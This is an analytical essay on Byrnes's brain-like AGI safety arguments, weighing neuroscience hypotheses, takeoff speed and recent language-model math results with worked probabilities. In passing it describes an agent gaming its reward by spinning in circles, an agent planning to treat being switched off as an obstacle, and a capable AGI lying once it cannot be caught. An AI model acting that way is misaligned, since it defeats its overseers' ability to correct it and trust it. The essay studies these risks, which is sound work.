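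Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that some of a person's values are in how she divides up her options, and that neither reward nor value estimates fully capture them. She imagines Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes in separating meat from dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself which of the two to have. Someone who asked "spicy or mild?" might end up eating something else.

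A designer can choose how a maze-solving robot divides up its maze to suit the robot's reward, but people divide up their experience in ways that also depend on their language, culture and past. For example, French speakers watching a video were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages describe movement. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether abandoned values survive in this way, and a skeptic could call Masha's question a leftover habit. Even so, an AI that never checks whether a plan will hurt anyone could do harm, even if it would rate the harm as bad when asked.

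The accounts also disagree about whether reasoning can change desires without a new reward. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx treats reward signals as evidence about how good something is, not as what the agent is trying to obtain. Someone who wants a donut may immediately want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even without a new reward. If so, Ana could come to dislike the idea of heroin just by learning about it, and engineers might be able to correct an AI's desires with evidence. Byrnes could answer that calories already felt bad to the person reading the label. A clearer test would use a fact that had no bad associations for the person and whose importance they had to work out.

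Byrnes would trace even Ana's considered judgment against heroin to innate drives. He discusses a hunger striker whose desire for freedom feels like part of her, while her hunger feels like an intrusion. He thinks both desires come from innate drives, but the desire for freedom has an advantage. To plan ahead and limit her own future choices, she has to think about herself, which brings to mind how she would look to others and so arouses pride. This account explains why people identify with some desires and not others only if pride is itself innate.

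*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) calls the reward function "by far our most important intervention point". It also says that if engineers copied only the human reward for other people's pleasure, a powerful AGI might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. People would get enormous reward but lose nearly everything they care about, so an AGI that looked for human values in human reward circuits would make a terrible mistake.

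Byrnes hopes that approval reward would prevent this, because it leads people to take pride in being honest and in respecting what others want. He doubts it would be enough in a very powerful AGI. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught, and an AGI might become so capable that it could no longer plausibly be caught. But he notes that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whom they can't deceive or brainwash into approving.

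## How far should confidence move if a hypothesis fails?

If neuroscientists refute one of the four hypotheses, the effect on a safety conclusion depends mostly on how likely the conclusion would be without it. For a conclusion C and a hypothesis H:

P(C) = P(C given H) × P(H) + P(C given not-H) × P(not-H)

The rule averages the probability of C if H is true and the probability of C if H is false, giving more weight to the likelier case. The probabilities below are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose H has a probability of 0.7, and C has a probability of 0.8 if H is true.

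| | C has other support | C depends heavily on H |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(C given not-H) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| P(C) at the start | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| P(C) if H turns out false | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| P(C) if H turns out true | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The 0.74 comes from 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3. Refuting H lowers confidence in C by 14 percentage points in one case and 42 in the other. Confirming H changes that confidence less, because H was already likely. Refuting H would raise our confidence in C if C were more probable without H, as is the case for some of the worrying conclusions.

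A single experiment seldom refutes a hypothesis outright. If a study lowers P(H) from 0.7 to 0.5, C falls only to 0.70 in the first case and to 0.50 in the second.

How far confidence should fall also depends on how wrong the hypothesis is. Suppose that if H is false, there is an 80% chance it is only slightly wrong, which leaves confidence in C at 0.7, and a 20% chance it is badly wrong, which leaves confidence in C at 0.2. The weighted average is the 0.6 in the table. An experiment showing that H is slightly wrong would therefore lower confidence in C from 0.74 to 0.70, and one showing that H is badly wrong would lower it to 0.20.

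### Links between the hypotheses

Byrnes counts cortical uniformity as a reason to believe that the cortex learns from scratch, so bad news for uniformity is also bad news for learning from scratch. Suppose uniformity has a probability of 0.5. Learning from scratch has a probability of 0.95 if the cortex is uniform and 0.6 if it isn't:

P(learning from scratch) = 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.775

Refuting uniformity lowers the probability that the cortex learns from scratch to 0.60. A conclusion can therefore lose support even if the argument for it never mentions uniformity. Suppose the probability that programmers can't point a goal at an unlabeled concept is 0.9 if the cortex learns from scratch and 0.5 if it doesn't. Refuting uniformity then lowers the overall probability of that conclusion from 0.81 to 0.74.

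The link is stronger in the other direction. With the same numbers, refuting learning from scratch lowers confidence in cortical uniformity from 0.5 to 0.11, because a uniform cortex would almost certainly have to learn from scratch.

Links between hypotheses also affect arguments that need two of them to be true, such as the argument for abrupt arrival. The chance that both are true is 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48%, where 0.5 is the probability of the first hypothesis and 0.95 is the probability of the second if the first is true. Multiplying 0.5 by the second's overall probability, 0.775, gives 39% because it treats the two as unrelated.

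The learning-from-scratch hypothesis also supports the claim about innate drives, because a cortex with no knowledge at birth needs another source for its first motives. If the cortex had a good deal of knowledge at birth, it might have some motives of its own.

### The direction of each change

The table shows how far confidence in each of the five conclusions would move if a hypothesis failed, for an AGI that copies the brain fairly closely. The entries are judgments and include the effects of the links.

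| What turns out to be true | Goals can't be pointed at concepts | Non-human goals by default | People could copy kindness | Abrupt, cheap arrival | Training could grow human values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cortex runs a few algorithms | Same | Same | Same | Slightly lower | Same |
| It runs hundreds | Slightly lower | Same | Same | Much lower | Slightly lower |
| It starts with edge detectors and a rough layout | Same | Same | Same | Slightly lower | Same |
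| It starts with concepts of people and their intentions | Lower | Slightly lower | Probably lower | Lower | Lower |
| Innate drives start all goals, but some goals outlast them | Same | Same | Lower | Same | Slightly higher |
| Some goals never depended on innate drives outside the cortex | Lower or higher | Lower or higher | Much lower | Same | Lower |
| Dopamine signals something other than reward prediction errors | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

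One entry needs correcting for people who build something less like a brain, because the concepts in their system would still be unlabeled even if a newborn's cortex had labeled ones.

### Many algorithms instead of one

Byrnes challenges people who expect slow progress to name a bottleneck that would let early brain-like systems do impressive things but keep them short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one, but a cortex with hundreds of different algorithms would provide one. Each algorithm that researchers worked out would add an ability, so the systems would improve in steps and people would have warning. In a footnote to *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes considers the possibility of 10,000 separate bottlenecks and answers it by referring back to his simple core of intelligence, but that answer doesn't work if uniformity has failed.

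He has another answer that depends less on uniformity. Neuroscientists have written about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, and he expects engineers to find any missing tricks in them once they understand the broad outline. This would work well if they needed a dozen tricks but badly if each area needed its own theory, because most of those details concern cells and connections rather than the rules by which areas learn.

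So confidence in an abrupt arrival should fall the most, but not to zero, because an older argument for it doesn't depend on a uniform cortex. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the idea of one general learning algorithm with evolved modularity, which treats the brain as a messy collection of special-purpose mechanisms. A messy brain would leave a lot of room for improvement. By Byrnes's account, the AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought human brains were so inefficient that an AI would soon be far better at AI research, and would then improve itself rapidly.

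Uniformity doesn't guarantee abruptness either. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* used AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without human games, to estimate that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times more computing power. That would be at most 300 gaming graphics cards if Byrnes is right that one could train a human-level AGI, but it could mean years of building data centers if he is wrong.

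A slower arrival is mostly good news. Byrnes thinks brain-like AIs will be of little help with alignment research, because any that are good enough to help will find it easier to invent superintelligence. This problem is much less likely if progress takes decades and produces many useful but limited systems along the way. Governments that monitor large data centers would also have more to observe.

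If the cortex turned out to have five algorithms, little of this relief would follow. Even if getting from impressive results to superintelligence then took five times as much work, Byrnes's upper estimate would rise from 30 person-years to 150, which is still tiny compared with the millions he infers from *AI 2027*.

### Knowledge at birth

Innate edge detectors would hardly affect the safety arguments, but innate concepts of people, intentions or fairness would weaken several of them. If those concepts were innate, designers who copied the brain closely could look for them, estimates based on a human lifetime would understate how much training is needed, and giving an AI a human-like childhood would not reproduce all human values.

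Innate content in the cortex would probably make the basis of human kindness harder to find, though it might make kindness easier to install in an AI. Researchers would have more to find, and the cortex would be harder to search than the hypothalamus because it has fewer distinct cell types for its size that experimenters could switch on and off separately. But an innate concept of a person would give the reward circuits something fixed to connect to. Engineers who found that concept might be able to leave out some of the learned predictors in Byrnes's account, which are hard to test.

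A bigger worry is that developers might succeed without copying the innate content. Byrnes argues that brains don't learn as language models do, citing deaf children in Nicaragua who created a grammatical sign language although nobody had shown them one. Steven Pinker has used the same children as evidence that people have an innate capacity for language. If Pinker is right and a copied cortex lacked that capacity, its developers would soon notice that it couldn't talk and would work on the problem until it could. But an AGI that lacked an innate concern for other people might do well on every commercial test, so competition wouldn't lead developers to add that concern.

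### Goals from somewhere else

Suppose innate drives give rise to every goal, but some goals later persist without them. Ana's sense of justice, for example, might have grown out of childhood rewards that it no longer depends on.

This would change how much an AGI's early training matters. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, Byrnes compares programmers to parents, who can influence a child living at home but not an adult who has lived far away for years. He suggests, as a starting point, that designers should mostly forget about the AGI's "childhood", because an AGI that keeps learning would eventually settle into whatever suited its reward function and the real world. If learned goals can persist after the rewards that produced them are gone, that advice is wrong. Designers would gain some influence, because they control early training. But a bad goal acquired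 early might also survive any later correction to the reward function, and researchers who wanted to copy human kindness would need to understand upbringing as well as the hypothalamus. Shard theory would gain slight support, since it expects learned influences to become independent of reward in this way.

If some human goals never depended on innate drives outside the cortex, there are two possible explanations. The cortex might contain an innate concern for others, in which case a close copy might be kinder than Byrnes expects. Or goals might arise from prediction itself, as in the virtual zebrafish with its single objective. Nothing suggests that such goals would be kind, and programmers would have less control over them, because Byrnes's plan relies on shaping goals through a reward function that programmers can write however they like. The cortex without older brain parts that Hawkins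 considers safe might also have goals, which an engineer who built it as a harmless map would not expect.

In either case, researchers trying to copy kindness would be looking in the wrong place, or at least too few places. Marblestone suggests in Asterisk comparing the innate circuits of related species with different social instincts. He thinks this could turn Geoffrey Hinton's hope of giving AI something like a maternal instinct into a research program. The comparison would be much less informative if a mother's concern came largely from her cortex.

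### A different job for dopamine

If dopamine sets the rate of learning or marks events whose causes are worth finding, the safety conclusions barely change. Suppose the claim that brain-like AGI would have non-human goals by default has a probability of 0.75 if innate circuits supply the reward function and 0.45 if they don't. If the probability that innate circuits supply it is 0.8, the claim has an overall probability of 0.69. A new theory of dopamine changes none of these numbers as long as it still starts from innately meaningful events, as ANCCR does.

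Confidence in the conclusion would fall if the same discovery made an innate reward function less likely. If the probability of that function fell from 0.8 to 0.4, confidence in the conclusion would fall to 0.57. To count against an innate reward function, an experiment would have to show that animals acquire lasting goals without any innate signal. Finding that dopamine responds to neutral cues, as it did in Costa and colleagues' rats, would not be enough, because those rats also learned from food.

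Engineers can also ignore parts of the biology. Even if a mouse learns one-tenth as much from each reward when rewards come ten times as often, a programmer can choose a different learning rule.

### Engineers may build it anyway

Whatever a newborn's cortex contains, engineers can start a network from random connection strengths, write a reward function and train it, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. If such a system became generally intelligent, its concepts would still be unlabeled, and engineers would still need a reward function that made it care about people. Both claims are about the machine, so no discovery about the brain can refute them.

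Byrnes's account of how developers correct such systems doesn't mention the brain either. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, an AI agent collected points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of finishing the race. Programmers can easily deal with this by turning the agent off, changing the reward or the course, and training it again. The method works until an agent, like the one rewarded for a bank balance, plans well enough to treat being turned off as an obstacle.

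His stronger claim depends more on the neuroscience. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that without a conceptual breakthrough this kind of AI will not be even "slightly nice". For that to be true, the reward function must fail to guarantee kindness, and nothing else in the learning process can tend to produce it. The second condition is close to what he claims about the human brain. If he is wrong about the brain, we should be less sure of the prediction, even for a machine that doesn't copy the brain.

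One objection to the idea that the danger survives if a hypothesis fails is that there may be little reason to expect a system unlike the brain to become generally intelligent. Byrnes says his strongest argument that an important learning algorithm remains undiscovered is that the human cortex already runs one. If the cortex turns out to be partly trained by evolution, or to have motives of its own, nobody has an example of a general intelligence that started from random connections and learned from a separate reward function. AlphaZero learned this way, but only to play board games, whose rules fit in a short program.

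The objection is about whether the system will work, not about how it will behave if it does:

P(dangerous system) = P(the design becomes capable) × P(dangerous given capable)

Suppose a capable system of this kind has a 0.7 chance of being dangerous. If the brain is an example of the design, we might give the design a 0.6 chance of producing a capable system within some period, which makes the overall chance of a dangerous system 0.42. If the brain isn't an example, those figures might fall to 0.3 and 0.21. The objection can halve our estimate of the risk from this design, even though a capable system would still have a 0.7 chance of being dangerous.

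It is hard to say how far the chance of capability should fall. Language models also start from random connection strengths and have become competent at a very wide range of tasks, so a random start is no obstacle. However, they had human writing to imitate. The brain would still be an example of a generally intelligent design that fits in a small genome, whichever parts of it turn out to be innate. But we would lose evidence that general intelligence can come from combining a random start, a programmed reward, and little or no imitation.

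We would also lose a precedent. People are the only generally intelligent agents we know of, and many of them care about strangers, but we could not rely on that precedent for a system that learned in a very different way. If this raised the probability that a capable system would be dangerous from 0.7 to 0.8, the overall probability of danger would be 0.24 instead of 0.21.

### The likelihood of the brain-like route

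All of these conclusions also depend on whether anyone builds brain-like AGI before some other kind. Suppose the probability of that is 0.3, and a safety conclusion has a probability of 0.74 if it happens. The chance that brain-like AGI comes first and the conclusion holds is then about 0.22. If refuting a hypothesis lowers the 0.74 to 0.60, this chance falls only slightly, to 0.18.

The hypothesis may also affect which kind of AGI comes first. If the cortex runs hundreds of algorithms, researchers will take longer to copy it, which makes another kind of AGI more likely to arrive before a brain-like one. If the probability that brain-like AGI comes first fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the combined figure would be 0.12. More than half of the total drop would then come from that change rather than from the argument about what a brain-like AGI would do.

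People disagree widely about this probability. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that more than 95% of those working on AI alignment, safety and governance saw language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He wrote that language models would never get there, whatever further training or software developers added. Marblestone notes that Byrnes's picture overlaps with the route to AGI favored by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. But the commenter who discussed AlphaGo Zero gave brain-like AGI less than even odds, even assuming that AGI will be very different from language models. Byrnes himself concedes that people rarely overlook a hugely profitable invention for years, and the few exceptions he gives include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

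AGI might be neither a language model nor an artificial brain. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, supposes for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI and asks how different a new paradigm would need to be. It arranges past discoveries like a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s to deep learning in 2010, the design behind language models in 2017, and longer reasoning before answering in 2024. A successor might branch off very late and share most of its design with today's models.

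One likely change is continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares current models to the man in the film *Memento* who can't form new memories and has to rely on notes. To update a model properly, developers have to retrain it on the old material along with the new. A language model that could learn as it worked would be more like a brain in that respect, and any analysis of its concepts would go out of date, as Byrnes warns. His argument about unlabeled concepts would apply to it almost in full, but his argument about non-human goals would apply only in part, because the model would still have begun by imitating people. A single probability for "brain-like" AGI hides this difference, so it is better to ask which features of the brain each argument needs.

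### Language models and new mathematics

In January 2026, Byrnes wrote that language models "can't really 'figure things out' beyond the human distribution" the way societies of people can. He meant that they can't go well beyond what people already know. He also said that they fell "wildly, comically short" of founding and growing a company without help, and that they could not invent language if their training data contained none.

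On August 1, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten problems on which nobody had improved the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI said each cost under $2,000, but didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

In September, another unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) describes a dispute over credit between OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. The dispute leaves uncertain how much of the idea came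 from the model, but not whether the equations can break down.

These results refute the simplest reading of Byrnes's claim. Language models can find proofs that no person had found, including proofs that experts had wanted for decades. The systems still count as language models in his sense, because he uses the term for models with extra training, tools and supporting software.

His considered view is harder to refute. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, from the summer of 2026, he argues that most of what these models can do still comes from imitating text. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then makes a comparatively small adjustment. A small adjustment can have a large effect, as one of his examples shows. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps in a row:

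| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the proof |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| 95% | 36% |

The model goes from hopeless to quite successful, although it could already produce every step. Commenters objected to the post's emphasis on imitation on related grounds. They argued that reinforcement learning may contribute little information, but that this information could include the model's goals and its general ability to reason, which matter far more for safety than facts about pastries.

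Byrnes also compares the new proofs with AlphaZero, which in training runs of up to 72 hours went past ideas that chess and Go players had built up over centuries. But mathematicians can understand a proof like the one for the unit distance conjecture with concepts they already have. He says they learn from it roughly as we learn a stranger's name. One commenter replied that human discoveries in mathematics also often involve a small new idea that rearranges familiar ones. Byrnes agreed only for small enough steps. He argued that language models had done nothing comparable to what mathematicians have built together over centuries, up to the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures connecting number theory with other parts of mathematics.

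That is true, but the Navier–Stokes result came after he made the comparison, and it is a much bigger step than most mathematicians ever take, though it isn't a new branch of mathematics. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, warned about such a case. According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), he imagined a company running the whole search in private with enormous computing power, solving the problem but adding almost nothing to mathematics. The solution also didn't change how engineers use the equations, as Plus' *Has AI cracked 1m maths problem* points out.

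Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so a model can make many attempts and keep the one that works. Nobody can check a business plan that way, so the results are weak evidence about Byrnes's example of the company, and they are no evidence about whether a model could invent language.

How far results like these should lower the probability of brain-like AGI depends on how strongly they support W, the claim that language models will reach AGI without a fundamentally new algorithm. Suppose W started at 0.5. If the results had a probability of 0.8 given W and 0.4 otherwise, W rises to 0.67. But Byrnes says it is tricky to turn his view into concrete predictions about what future models will or won't do. Someone who thinks his view was always compatible with these results might replace the 0.4 with 0.7, and then W rises only to 0.53. If brain-like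 AGI keeps the same share of the probability that W is false, its own probability falls from 0.3 to 0.20 in the first case and to 0.28 in the second.

The larger change seems fairer, because few people who read his January statement would have concluded that a language model might resolve a Millennium Prize problem within nine months. A view compatible with any result in mathematics would also gain no support if the models failed at something else.

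But the results also suggest that AI systems able to solve famous problems may do much more of the search for the brain's algorithm than Byrnes expected. Brain-like AGI would then be less likely to be the first AGI, but it might arrive sooner. Refuting uniformity would also be less reassuring, because thousands of AI systems might work out hundreds of cortical algorithms much faster than the decades human teams would need.
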